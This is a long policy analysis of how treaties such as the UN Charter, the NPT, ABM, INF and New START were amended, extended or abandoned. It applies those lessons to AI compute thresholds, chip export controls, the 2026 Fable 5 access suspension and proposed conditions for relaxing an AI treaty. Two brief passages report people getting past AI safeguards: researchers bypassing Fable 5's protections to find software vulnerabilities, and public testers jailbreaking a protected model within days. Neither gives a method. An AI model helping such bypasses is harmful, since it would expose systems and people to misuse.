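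A conference to review the UN Charter normally needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly and nine members of the Security Council (seven before the Council expanded). In 1955, the question went on the Assembly's agenda automatically, and a simple majority of the Assembly was enough, along with seven Council members. But any change to the Charter would still need ratification by two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Council. According to the UN's page on Charter amendments, the same condition applies to amendments made without a conference. A permanent member therefore can't lose its veto unless it agrees.

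The State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs*, a briefing for the American delegation, predicted that the Soviet Union would refuse to ratify any change to the veto, and that other permanent members would reject changes wanted by poorer countries and opponents of colonial rule. Few countries were pressing for a conference to review the UN Charter, and some feared that it would increase tensions. The United States favoured agreeing in principle to hold one but leaving the date open, partly because 1956 was an election year.

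The Assembly agreed to hold a conference "at an appropriate time" and asked a committee of all the members to suggest when. The committee was due to report in 1957 but was still reporting in 1959, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1959). Its 1965 report was two pages long. No general review conference had met as of late November 2026.

Governments have amended the UN Charter without changing the veto. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* describes the expansion of the Security Council from 11 members to 15, which took effect in 1965. France and the Soviet Union had voted against it in the General Assembly, but both ratified it. By then, dozens of new African and Asian states had joined the UN, and neither government wanted to be blamed for shutting them out. Members have also changed how the veto works in practice.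 Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the Council has long allowed resolutions to pass when a permanent member abstains, and the International Court of Justice accepted this reading in 1971.

Neither route has brought in countries such as India and Brazil as permanent members. Mint's *World leaders almost all agree on one thing* reported from the General Assembly in September 2026 that nearly all members want reform, but the five permanent members show no interest in giving up power. The leaders of three of those five committed to reforming the UN to respond better to global challenges in the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, published by Xinhua and dated 19 November 2026, but did not mention the veto or new permanent seats.

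*Reviewing the UN Charter* (Ryan, 2026) argues that a review conference would be worthwhile even if amendment is unlikely, because other countries could formally set out the changes they want and put public pressure on the permanent members. The 1965 expansion of the Security Council gives this some support, since pressure worked then, but the permanent members gave up fairly little. The MIRI draft's review conference could change nothing itself, so it too would rely on pressure, which might not be enough to win larger concessions.

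### The NPT: one chance to bargain

The NPT bars most of its parties from having nuclear weapons, and in the 1960s several governments were unwilling to accept that permanently. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a treaty of unlimited duration. Italy and others objected because they could not know what weapons their neighbours might have decades later. The final text, agreed in 1968, therefore required a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect, where a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

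That conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension, while some non-nuclear countries, including Indonesia, preferred a series of 25-year periods. Having to decide again after each period would have kept pressure on the nuclear powers to disarm, a goal they had promised in Article VI to negotiate towards. The main argument for an indefinite extension was that a country can give up nuclear weapons more safely if it expects its neighbours to do so permanently. If the treaty might end in 2020, governments would have a reason to start preparing for that several years earlier.

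More than 100 of the 178 parties co-sponsored a proposal for indefinite extension, so it already had a majority. The conference adopted it without a vote, together with political commitments to hold a stronger review every five years, conclude a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, start negotiating a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, and work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

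Governments finished the test ban treaty on time, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. They never concluded a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons or created a Middle Eastern zone free of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. Russia and the United States greatly reduced their arsenals, but mainly through agreements with each other, the last of which has expired.

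Non-nuclear countries may still have made a sensible trade in 1995, because most of them benefit when their neighbours have no nuclear weapons. They also knew that the extension was permanent and that the promises they received were political, so the concession was not unforeseen. But they had used up their best opportunity to bargain, and to amend the treaty now, they would need the consent of all five recognised nuclear powers. A country that wanted an AI agreement to last could offer a binding promise of compute or access in return for permanence, but it would then have less reason to keep that promise.

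The text also did not specify what would happen if no form of extension won a majority. Lawyers disagreed about whether the treaty would then lapse. The parties never had to settle the question, but the uncertainty may have made delegations that wanted the treaty to survive more willing to accept an indefinite extension.

### The ABM and INF treaties: leaving when amendment fails

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against long-range missiles. The idea was that neither would attack if it could not block the other's retaliation. A 1974 amendment limited each country to 100 interceptor missiles at one site, around either its capital or a field of missile silos. The treaty had no end date, but a supreme-interests clause allowed either country to withdraw with six months' notice, as in Miotti's draft.

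By the late 1990s, many American officials were more worried about North Korea than about Russia. North Korea had tested a three-stage rocket over Japan in 1998. The Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty so that the United States could place interceptors in Alaska. Russia refused, fearing that a small system would grow into a much larger one. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

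By 2017, the United States had deployed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had allowed 100, but not in those places or for defending the whole country. A modest amendment might have kept much of the treaty in force, at least for a while, though Russia could not be sure that the United States would stop there.

The withdrawal seemed to do little damage at the time. President Vladimir Putin called it a mistake but no threat to Russia's security, and in May 2002 he and Bush signed a treaty to cut deployed warheads by about two thirds over ten years. But the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018, Putin presented several new weapons for evading missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal. Russia might have developed some of them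 anyway, so nobody can say how much of the later competition the withdrawal caused.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 ended for more than one reason. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. From 2014, the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. China had never been a party, so it was free to build such missiles. In 2017, the commander of American forces in the Pacific told Congress that more than 90% of China's land-based missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it.

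Russia violated the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but China's missile build-up was lawful because China was not a party. The United States and the Soviet Union were thinking mainly about Europe when they accepted the ban, which later put Washington and Moscow at a disadvantage in Asia. Both knew about the problem by 2007, when they jointly invited other countries to join, but China had no reason to accept. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, the treaty ended on 2 August, and American forces tested a missile of a previously banned type 16 days later. A compute agreement between today's two AI leaders could run into the same difficulty if a third country caught up.

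Other parties may dispute whether a state that invokes a supreme-interests clause has left. North Korea gave three months' notice of withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, then suspended the notice with one day to go. In January 2003, it announced that it would leave the next day, on the grounds that only one day of the notice period remained. Finke cites this as a withdrawal whose legitimacy other signatories dispute. Drafters could avoid this particular argument by requiring a state that suspends its notice to give the full notice again before leaving.

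### New START: an end date with no successor

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers. Its initial term was ten years, starting in February 2011, and the parties could extend it once, for up to five years. They did so in February 2021, two days before it would have expired.

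In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges but said it would still observe the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, relaying the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports that Russia offered to keep the warhead limit for another year if Washington did the same, and that Moscow says it received no answer.

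Accounts of what followed New START's expiry differ. Two days afterwards, Lewis and Stein's (2026) podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. But in October, *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that since the expiry there had been no formal limits, no tacit understanding and no talks on a new agreement, for the first time since the 1970s. Some older agreements to prevent accidents and misunderstandings remain in force, but they don't limit arsenals.

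The United States does not want to limit its arsenal while China's grows, and says a new agreement must include China. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China has more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and insists that the two larger powers make substantial cuts first. Russia says future talks must take account of British and French weapons. Replacing a two-country agreement could therefore require concessions from five countries.

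When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no limits. Kang adds that Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way to communicate in a crisis. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reported that officials had little hope of a major deal before the summit.

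The end of New START has limited immediate effect because neither country can quickly build a much larger arsenal, although both could put more warheads on existing missiles fairly soon. The lapse of an AI agreement could matter within weeks, as soon as developers started training runs they had already prepared.

Countries can also keep observing a limit informally after it expires. When the SALT I freeze on launchers ended in October 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union each announced that they would keep to it while they negotiated a successor. They could do this because both still wanted the limits, whereas in 2026 Washington did not want to remain bound by a limit that left out China.

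### Who could block change, and what happened if they did

| Agreement | Who benefited most from the terms | Who could block a change | What applied without a new deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's interim agreements | The United States | The United States | The old terms |
| Montreal Protocol (adjustments) | No single group | One third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | The old limits |
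| UN Charter | The five permanent members | Each permanent member | The old terms |
| NPT (1995 extension) | The nuclear powers, though most others gained security | A majority of the parties | Unclear |
| ABM Treaty, by 2001 | Russia | Either party | The old limits, until one party left |
| INF Treaty, by 2019 | China, which was not a party | Either party | The old limits, until one party left |
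| New START | Both parties, at first | Either party | No limits |

The UN Charter and the ABM Treaty both allowed vetoes over amendments, which can trap weak states in an agreement while doing little to hold a strong one. India and Brazil can't change the Charter and have no better organisation to join, so they remain in the UN on terms they dislike. The United States couldn't change the ABM Treaty either, but it was strong enough to leave and build the missile defences it wanted. Harsher exit terms, like those in the MIRI draft, would not correct this imbalance.

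Changing what happens by default when talks fail would not necessarily help weak states. States that benefit from the old terms can stall if those terms continue, and states that would rather be free of the limits can stall if everything lapses. The United States did not stall over Intelsat even though the default favoured it, so the default was not decisive there.

Past agreements suggest that a smaller state in an AI agreement is more likely to get bad terms corrected if it keeps something that the leading countries cannot easily replace. In the Intelsat case, the United States still needed ground stations, radio frequencies and goodwill from other countries. The developing countries that gave up their favourable seabed rules in 1994 needed the rich countries' participation. In 1995 the nuclear powers made promises to non-nuclear countries because they needed their votes, then fell short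 on several once they no longer needed those votes. The Netherlands will have this kind of leverage for as long as nobody else can make ASML's machines.

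## What existing AI thresholds, chip controls and access decisions show

Since 2022, governments have regulated AI models based on the compute used to train them, rationed chips by country and decided who may use particular systems. These rules are domestic laws, unilateral orders or bilateral deals, and governments have reversed several within months. They are therefore poor evidence about lock-in, but they show how well officials predicted AI's development when they had to set numerical limits.

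### A European number that nobody has changed

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against intruders. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Because crossing the threshold brings scrutiny rather than a ban, a badly chosen threshold does less damage here than it would in a treaty that prohibited larger training runs.

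EU negotiators settled on the AI Act's training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in December 2023, when GPT-4 was one of very few models above it. By mid-2025, about 30 models exceeded it. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months.

The drafters expected the threshold to become outdated, so they required the Commission to amend it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this by delegated act, which is easier than amending most treaties. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

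France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) relayed a report that an internal Commission note listed a review among the year's priorities. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the duties on high-risk systems but did not suspend those on general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine the developers of general-purpose models, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. In late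 November the threshold was still 10^25.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to single out the leading developers should rise as chips get cheaper and more developers can afford large training runs. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a threshold meant to cover every model above that level should fall.

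*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's science service, recommends setting the threshold to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By that standard, 10^25 FLOP was already too low in mid-2025. But Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, so the threshold was too high if the aim was to capture models of that ability. The Commission can partly address such cases by designating models below the threshold. Parties to a treaty would also disagree about whether a threshold should capture the leading models or all models above a certain ability. They would probably do so at the first review, when each already knew which answer suited its own companies.

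### An American number that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The Commerce Department could update both thresholds.

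President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. No publicly known model had passed 10^26 by then, although the order also required developers to report training runs they were planning. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released four weeks later, probably exceeded the threshold several times over. The revocation is weak evidence that the drafters chose the wrong threshold, since the order ended because the president changed, not because anyone had found the number wrong.

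California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, still uses the same compute threshold and requires a state agency to review the definition every year. The federal government has moved away from compute. In an executive order of June 2026, it asks companies to voluntarily submit models with advanced cyber capabilities for government inspection up to 30 days before other partners get them (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*). This avoids using compute as a proxy, but someone has to judge which capabilities count as advanced.

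### How fast a fixed cap erodes

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Suppose that training methods become *g* times more efficient each year. After *t* years, a run of that size does the work of *g*^*t* times as much compute at the start. Published estimates of *g* include 3, 6, 16 and 60, which lead to very different results after three years:

| Efficiency gain per year | A 10^24 FLOP run does the work of | Cap that would hold capability steady | Time to reach that cap on 16 H100s |
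|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times as much compute | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | About 27 days |
| 6 times | 216 times as much | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP | About 3 days |
| 16 times | 4,096 times as much | 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP | About 4 hours |
| 60 times | 216,000 times as much | 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP | About 5 minutes |

The last two columns show why lowering the cap each year might not work. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, could exceed the lowered cap in three or four days.

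The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which studied how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predict text. It found that the compute needed for a given level of accuracy halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 per year. The uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to factors of 5.3 to 1.8 per year.

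Higher estimates tend to come from scores on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning. Developers have raised these scores quickly through better data and extra training in reasoning, and sometimes by preparing models for the tests themselves. The estimates also depend on whether researchers track typical models or only each year's most efficient ones.

In an informal analysis in late 2025, Aaron Scher of MIRI reached a figure of about 60 by comparing the compute used by a leading model with the compute later models needed to match it. Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can copy published methods and train on the leading model's answers. Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, then trains a small one on its output that scores as well for 10^24. A researcher who counts only the small run would find a hundredfold gain in efficiency, but the small model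 could not have been trained with so little compute without the large one. A treaty that stopped large runs would prevent developers from making new large models to train small ones on, though they could still use the old ones.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that much of the measured improvement in algorithms appears only at large scale, and that small models have improved far more slowly. If so, a low cap might stay effective for longer than the table suggests. The table's bottom row also assumes three full years at the fastest of these rates, so it is not a forecast.

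A treaty that restricts research, as the MIRI draft does, aims to reduce *g*. If research effort fell to 10% of its earlier level, the top of Scher's guessed range, and the logarithm of *g* fell in proportion, the three-year multiplier would drop from 27 to about 1.4, or from 216,000 to about 3.4. Progress is unlikely to fall in exact proportion, especially if AI systems do some of the research, but even a much smaller effect would make the cap last longer. A government that wants a durable cap therefore has an incentive to restrict research, which is harder to undo than the cap.

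A treaty's limit on training starts to erode before the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues expect methods to improve between when their agreement is drafted and when it enters into force, so models trained at the permitted limit would be more capable than today's models of the same size, perhaps much more.

### Compute used after training

A threshold on training works best if training determines what a model can do. That has become less true since OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024. Models like o1 write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they often do better when allowed to write more.

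The compute a model uses to answer a question can vary widely without changing the training figure that a regulator sees. A standard model performs about two operations per parameter, or weight, to produce one token (a word or part of a word). With 100 billion parameters, a short answer of 500 tokens takes about 10^14 FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 10^16 FLOP. If it makes 100 such attempts and a checking program picks the best, the total is about 10^18 FLOP, ten thousand times as much as the short answer.

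In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation reported an unusually clear example of a model's score improving entirely through compute used after training. On the foundation's test of abstract puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with a modest amount of compute and 87.5% with about 172 times as much. The extra compute was expensive for a gain of about 12 percentage points, and extra reasoning helps much less on tasks where nobody can easily check which attempt is right.

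Erben and colleagues conclude that the link between a model's capability and the compute used in the main phase of its training has weakened. Developers now run models to generate training data for other models, or have a model improve by practising against itself, so it is often unclear which computation counts as training. Erben and colleagues suggest counting all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. They still regard training compute as the best measure available before release, because regulators can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check it. But they say that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, and that DeepSeek was the only leading maker of reasoning models to have published details of its methods. Treaty drafters would have the same limited information.

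A limit that looks equal could also favour the state with more chips. Suppose two countries accept the same cap on training, but one has ten times as much computing capacity. That country can run ten times as many copies of its best model, or let each copy reason ten times longer. The other country's negotiators might believe they had obtained parity. They could ask for a cap on total chips as well, but that would limit how much AI hospitals and businesses could use.

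### Chips built to fit the rules

American controls on chip sales to China ran into a similar problem. The rules of October 2022 covered chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia, which sold heavily in China, responded with versions of its leading products that had slower connections. In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the connection test and restricted those versions too.

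Nvidia then designed the H20. Its arithmetic speed was about 15% of an H100's (148 trillion operations a second against 989 trillion), so it stayed within the new limits. But it could move data in and out of memory about a fifth faster than an H100. Memory speed often determines how quickly a trained model can produce text, so the H20 was good for running models even though it was poor for training them. This mattered more once reasoning models spread. In 2023 the officials had anticipated one kind of workaround but not how much the use of chips would change.

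Policy then moved quickly in both directions:

- In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for the H20, which in effect stopped sales.
- In July it said that it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.
- In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there in return for a 25% share. The H200 has more than six times the H20's arithmetic speed.
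- In January 2026 the Commerce Department set the conditions, including a limit on sales to China of half the volume sold to American customers.

In November 2026, the H200 was still the most powerful chip that the United States would license for sale to China. A Chinese company could not base its plans on any of these export decisions for long. The Chinese government also discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025, so an American licence did not guarantee a sale.

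### A ranking of countries

The Biden administration came closest to a worldwide allocation of compute in January 2025, a week before it left office. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion put countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, would have had almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes would have had almost none.

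Most of the world fell into the middle tier. Each of these countries would by default have been able to import chips with a total processing performance (a measure of arithmetic speed) of 790 million through 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the allowance came to

790,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100s.

For comparison, xAI put about 100,000 H100s into a single site in 2024. Under the rule, a government could double its allowance by signing an agreement with Washington, small orders did not count towards the allowance, and approved companies could build much larger data centres if they met security conditions.

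The rule's middle tier included Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India. The rule also split the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and 17 below it, and the European Commission objected at once. Nobody had asked these countries to agree to the rule, so they had conceded nothing, but it shows how sorting countries into tiers can offend states whose goodwill its authors need.

The same rule restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If developers had published an open model trained with more compute than that, the threshold would have risen automatically to that model's level. Treaty drafters could copy this mechanism, since it needs no vote. But it depends only on compute, so an efficient open model such as DeepSeek-R1, released a week after the rule was announced, would not have raised the threshold.

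On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with middle-tier countries. Because the limit of 50,000 chips was never enforced, officials did not learn whether it was sensible.

Trump landed in Saudi Arabia the same day. The United States and the United Arab Emirates soon announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, most of them for American companies operating there. The UAE, a middle-tier country, could then have imported in one year ten times its default allowance for three years. The actual approvals came later and were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department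 authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to each of two companies, G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia. A Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each company's share alone exceeded the default allowance its whole country would have had.

The Gulf states got better terms because they had money, energy and land, and because the US president wanted a deal. A poorer country in the middle tier no longer has a formal ceiling, but it has also lost a published entitlement. It now depends on American licensing decisions, which can be more or less generous than a quota.

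### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners working on cyber defence. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

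The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it also cut off Americans, whom the order did not name. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that any internal tool that passed requests to the models might count as an export if a foreign colleague could use it, so checking logins might not have been enough. The same article called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

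The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. It also says its tests showed that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, though it had a commercial interest in that conclusion. If that is right, the order denied allied users an ability they could already get from China. The government may still have reasonably worried about what else the technique might get the model to do, and a short suspension gave it time to find out.

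On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company for two weeks to "analyze and approve" the model (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but the filter also flags more harmless coding requests.

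The US lifted its controls on Anthropic's models with conditions attached. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for its future models, according to a letter from Lutnick described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department could reimpose the controls if the company fell short or circumstances changed. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

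Foreign governments had no part in this. Anthropic says that Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet British citizens lost access on the same terms as everyone else. Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch" and called for the EU to secure its own AI. Countries in good standing under MacAskill's plan could lose access in the same way. Before signing such a treaty, a government could ask for a minimum notice period and a right to keep running a model it already depends on.

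### Who can correct a mistake

Washington could undo these decisions quickly because it needed nobody else's consent. It withdrew the country tiers after four months and the Anthropic controls after 18 days. If the United States and its 18 partners had written the tiers into a treaty with no special rule for amendments, any partner could have held up a change to the limits the others had promised it. A partner that feared competition from Gulf data centres would have had a reason to do so.

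Errors in domestic rules therefore look easier to correct than errors in a treaty, at least for the state that makes the rules. Rapid changes may harm others, though. NDTV Profit reports that the suspension was commercially costly for Anthropic, and that critics thought it gave Chinese developers valuable time. A foreign hospital or bank that had built its services on Fable 5 would have had less than a day to find a replacement. This is the hold-up problem again. A treaty could reduce it by making access harder to withdraw, but the same terms would make a dangerous model harder to recall.

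The European threshold shows that an easy amendment procedure is not enough to keep a number up to date. No single member state can veto a new number, and the Commission is legally required to act when one is needed, but the old number has stayed in place while officials discuss changing it. The delay may be partly deliberate, since companies value predictable rules and a change could remove some models from scrutiny. A treaty body could stall for the same reasons. Drafters could make delay less harmful by giving the number an expiry date, or by tying it to a published measure, as the American rule on model weights was meant to do.

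## Proposed clauses for relaxing, reviewing and leaving an AI agreement

An AI agreement could keep its threshold up to date and still trap its parties if nobody has settled when the limits should loosen, who decides, and how a party can leave. Most drafters have concentrated on the restrictions, but a July 2026 paper by Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, addresses these questions.

Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have capped the compute that anyone may use to train an AI system, while a few weaker states stay outside the agreement. No party can switch off another's data centres, so a great power complies mainly to protect its reputation. A relaxation condition raises the cap once it is met. Finke imagines a series of gradual increases, and treats a condition that ends the agreement outright as a special case. He surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found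 none that specified what success would bring the treaty to an end. Their drafters mainly planned for parties that wanted to leave early, so the drafters of an AI agreement would have little to copy.

### What a good condition would do

Finke judges conditions by four criteria. One is accuracy, meaning how closely a condition tracks the real danger from advanced AI. States may disagree about this even if they all support the cap, because one may fear runaway AI, another engineered pandemics, and a third unemployment. An accurate condition must also be hard to game. AI companies would work to satisfy its wording whether or not their systems were safe, and other groups might try to keep the cap after the danger had passed.

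A condition is verifiable if all parties can tell when it holds, from evidence they trust. Verifiability often conflicts with accuracy. "Advanced AI is now safe to build" would be a perfectly accurate condition, but no inspector could confirm it. The parties could verify a fixed date, such as 1 January 2032, without inspections, but the date has nothing to do with safety.

Preservation of sovereignty means that a state keeps a plausible way to leave the agreement if its view of AI changes. Finke expects such views to change faster than in most areas of policy, and thinks that a state that cannot leave is more likely to cheat. His last criterion is precedent, since governments trust arrangements that have worked before.

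Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. A state that has made an unforeseen concession would probably put sovereignty first. An accurate condition loosens the cap when AI becomes safer, which may be long after the cap has started to harm that state far more than it expected.

The ranking depends on Finke's assumptions about the signatories. He assumes that they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when fear led them to accept unprecedented international inspections. He reasons that this fear will make states care less about sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He also assumes that they expect large economic gains from AI. Keeping a cap for too long would forfeit some of those gains, so accuracy matters more.

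The two governments that matter most don't clearly fit this description. Trump has said he wants to leave AI exactly where it is. Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as a powerful technology that the state can govern, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could come to threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down, as jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence*. Less fearful governments would give more weight to being able to leave an agreement and to conditions they could check.

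### Seven types of condition

Finke grades seven types of condition:

| Condition for loosening or ending the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
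| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

If an agreement sets no condition for relaxing a cap, the default rule of unanimous consent would apply. That works well if the parties consent once the danger has fallen, but not if one of them benefits from keeping an obsolete cap.

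The incident condition relies on evidence from the AI systems that people could still use under the cap. If those systems caused little harm, the parties would have some reason to allow stronger ones. The AI Risk Repository, a public database, counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors. Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose, and that a period with few incidents under the cap is weak evidence of what larger systems would do. It may also be unclear whether the AI, its user or its maker was responsible for a given harm, which makes a high grade for verifiability hard to justify.

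A global project could slow down without being overtaken, so its creation might justify relaxing the cap. The project would still have to work out when further development was safe. If the agreement required a particular state to join before the cap could rise, that state could keep the cap in place by staying out.

Preparedness, the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with shocks such as cyberattacks and mass unemployment. The parties could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. In Finke's example, the agreement would end if it were substantially reducing that chance, but he must mean the reverse. In a treaty, such a mistake could give one party an excuse to leave or to refuse to correct the wording.

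The parties could instead ask the council narrower questions, such as whether an AI system has been mathematically proven to meet certain safety requirements, whether there is a complete explanation of how a system produces its answers, or whether a system resists every attempt to misuse it. Finke doesn't recommend any of these in particular, and one of his examples shows that the last would be risky. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. After the test was opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A council that had raised the cap after the closed test could have learned within a week that the model's protections were inadequate.

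Finke based all these grades on his own judgement, without a survey or formal model. He rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his discussion but as medium in his summary table.

Small changes in the weights or ratings can also change how the conditions rank. Suppose low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and the criteria are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order of importance. Preparedness then scores 23, the absence of incidents 21 and a fixed time limit 19. If all four criteria count equally, the time limit comes first with 9, and preparedness gets 8. Under the original weights, lowering the incident condition's verifiability rating from high to low would cut its score from 21 to 17 and leave it tied for last place. These weights are invented, but any choice of weights would favor either a state that mainly fears AI or one that mainly fears being trapped in the agreement.

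### Finke's recommendation

Finke combines several of the conditions in a proposed five-year agreement. During that time, the parties would set up a new organisation to propose relaxation conditions, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. These conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree within the five years, they could extend the agreement for another two years or end it. A party could withdraw because of extraordinary events on four months' notice.

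Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose parties promised to study the problem and left binding limits to a later protocol. Because AI moves much faster than ozone loss, Finke reverses the order. The limits would apply at once, and the parties would work out how to loosen them after seeing how the cap affected safety research. Governments would accept a cap without knowing what they had to do to get it lifted, but the five-year limit stops this from becoming an open-ended concession.

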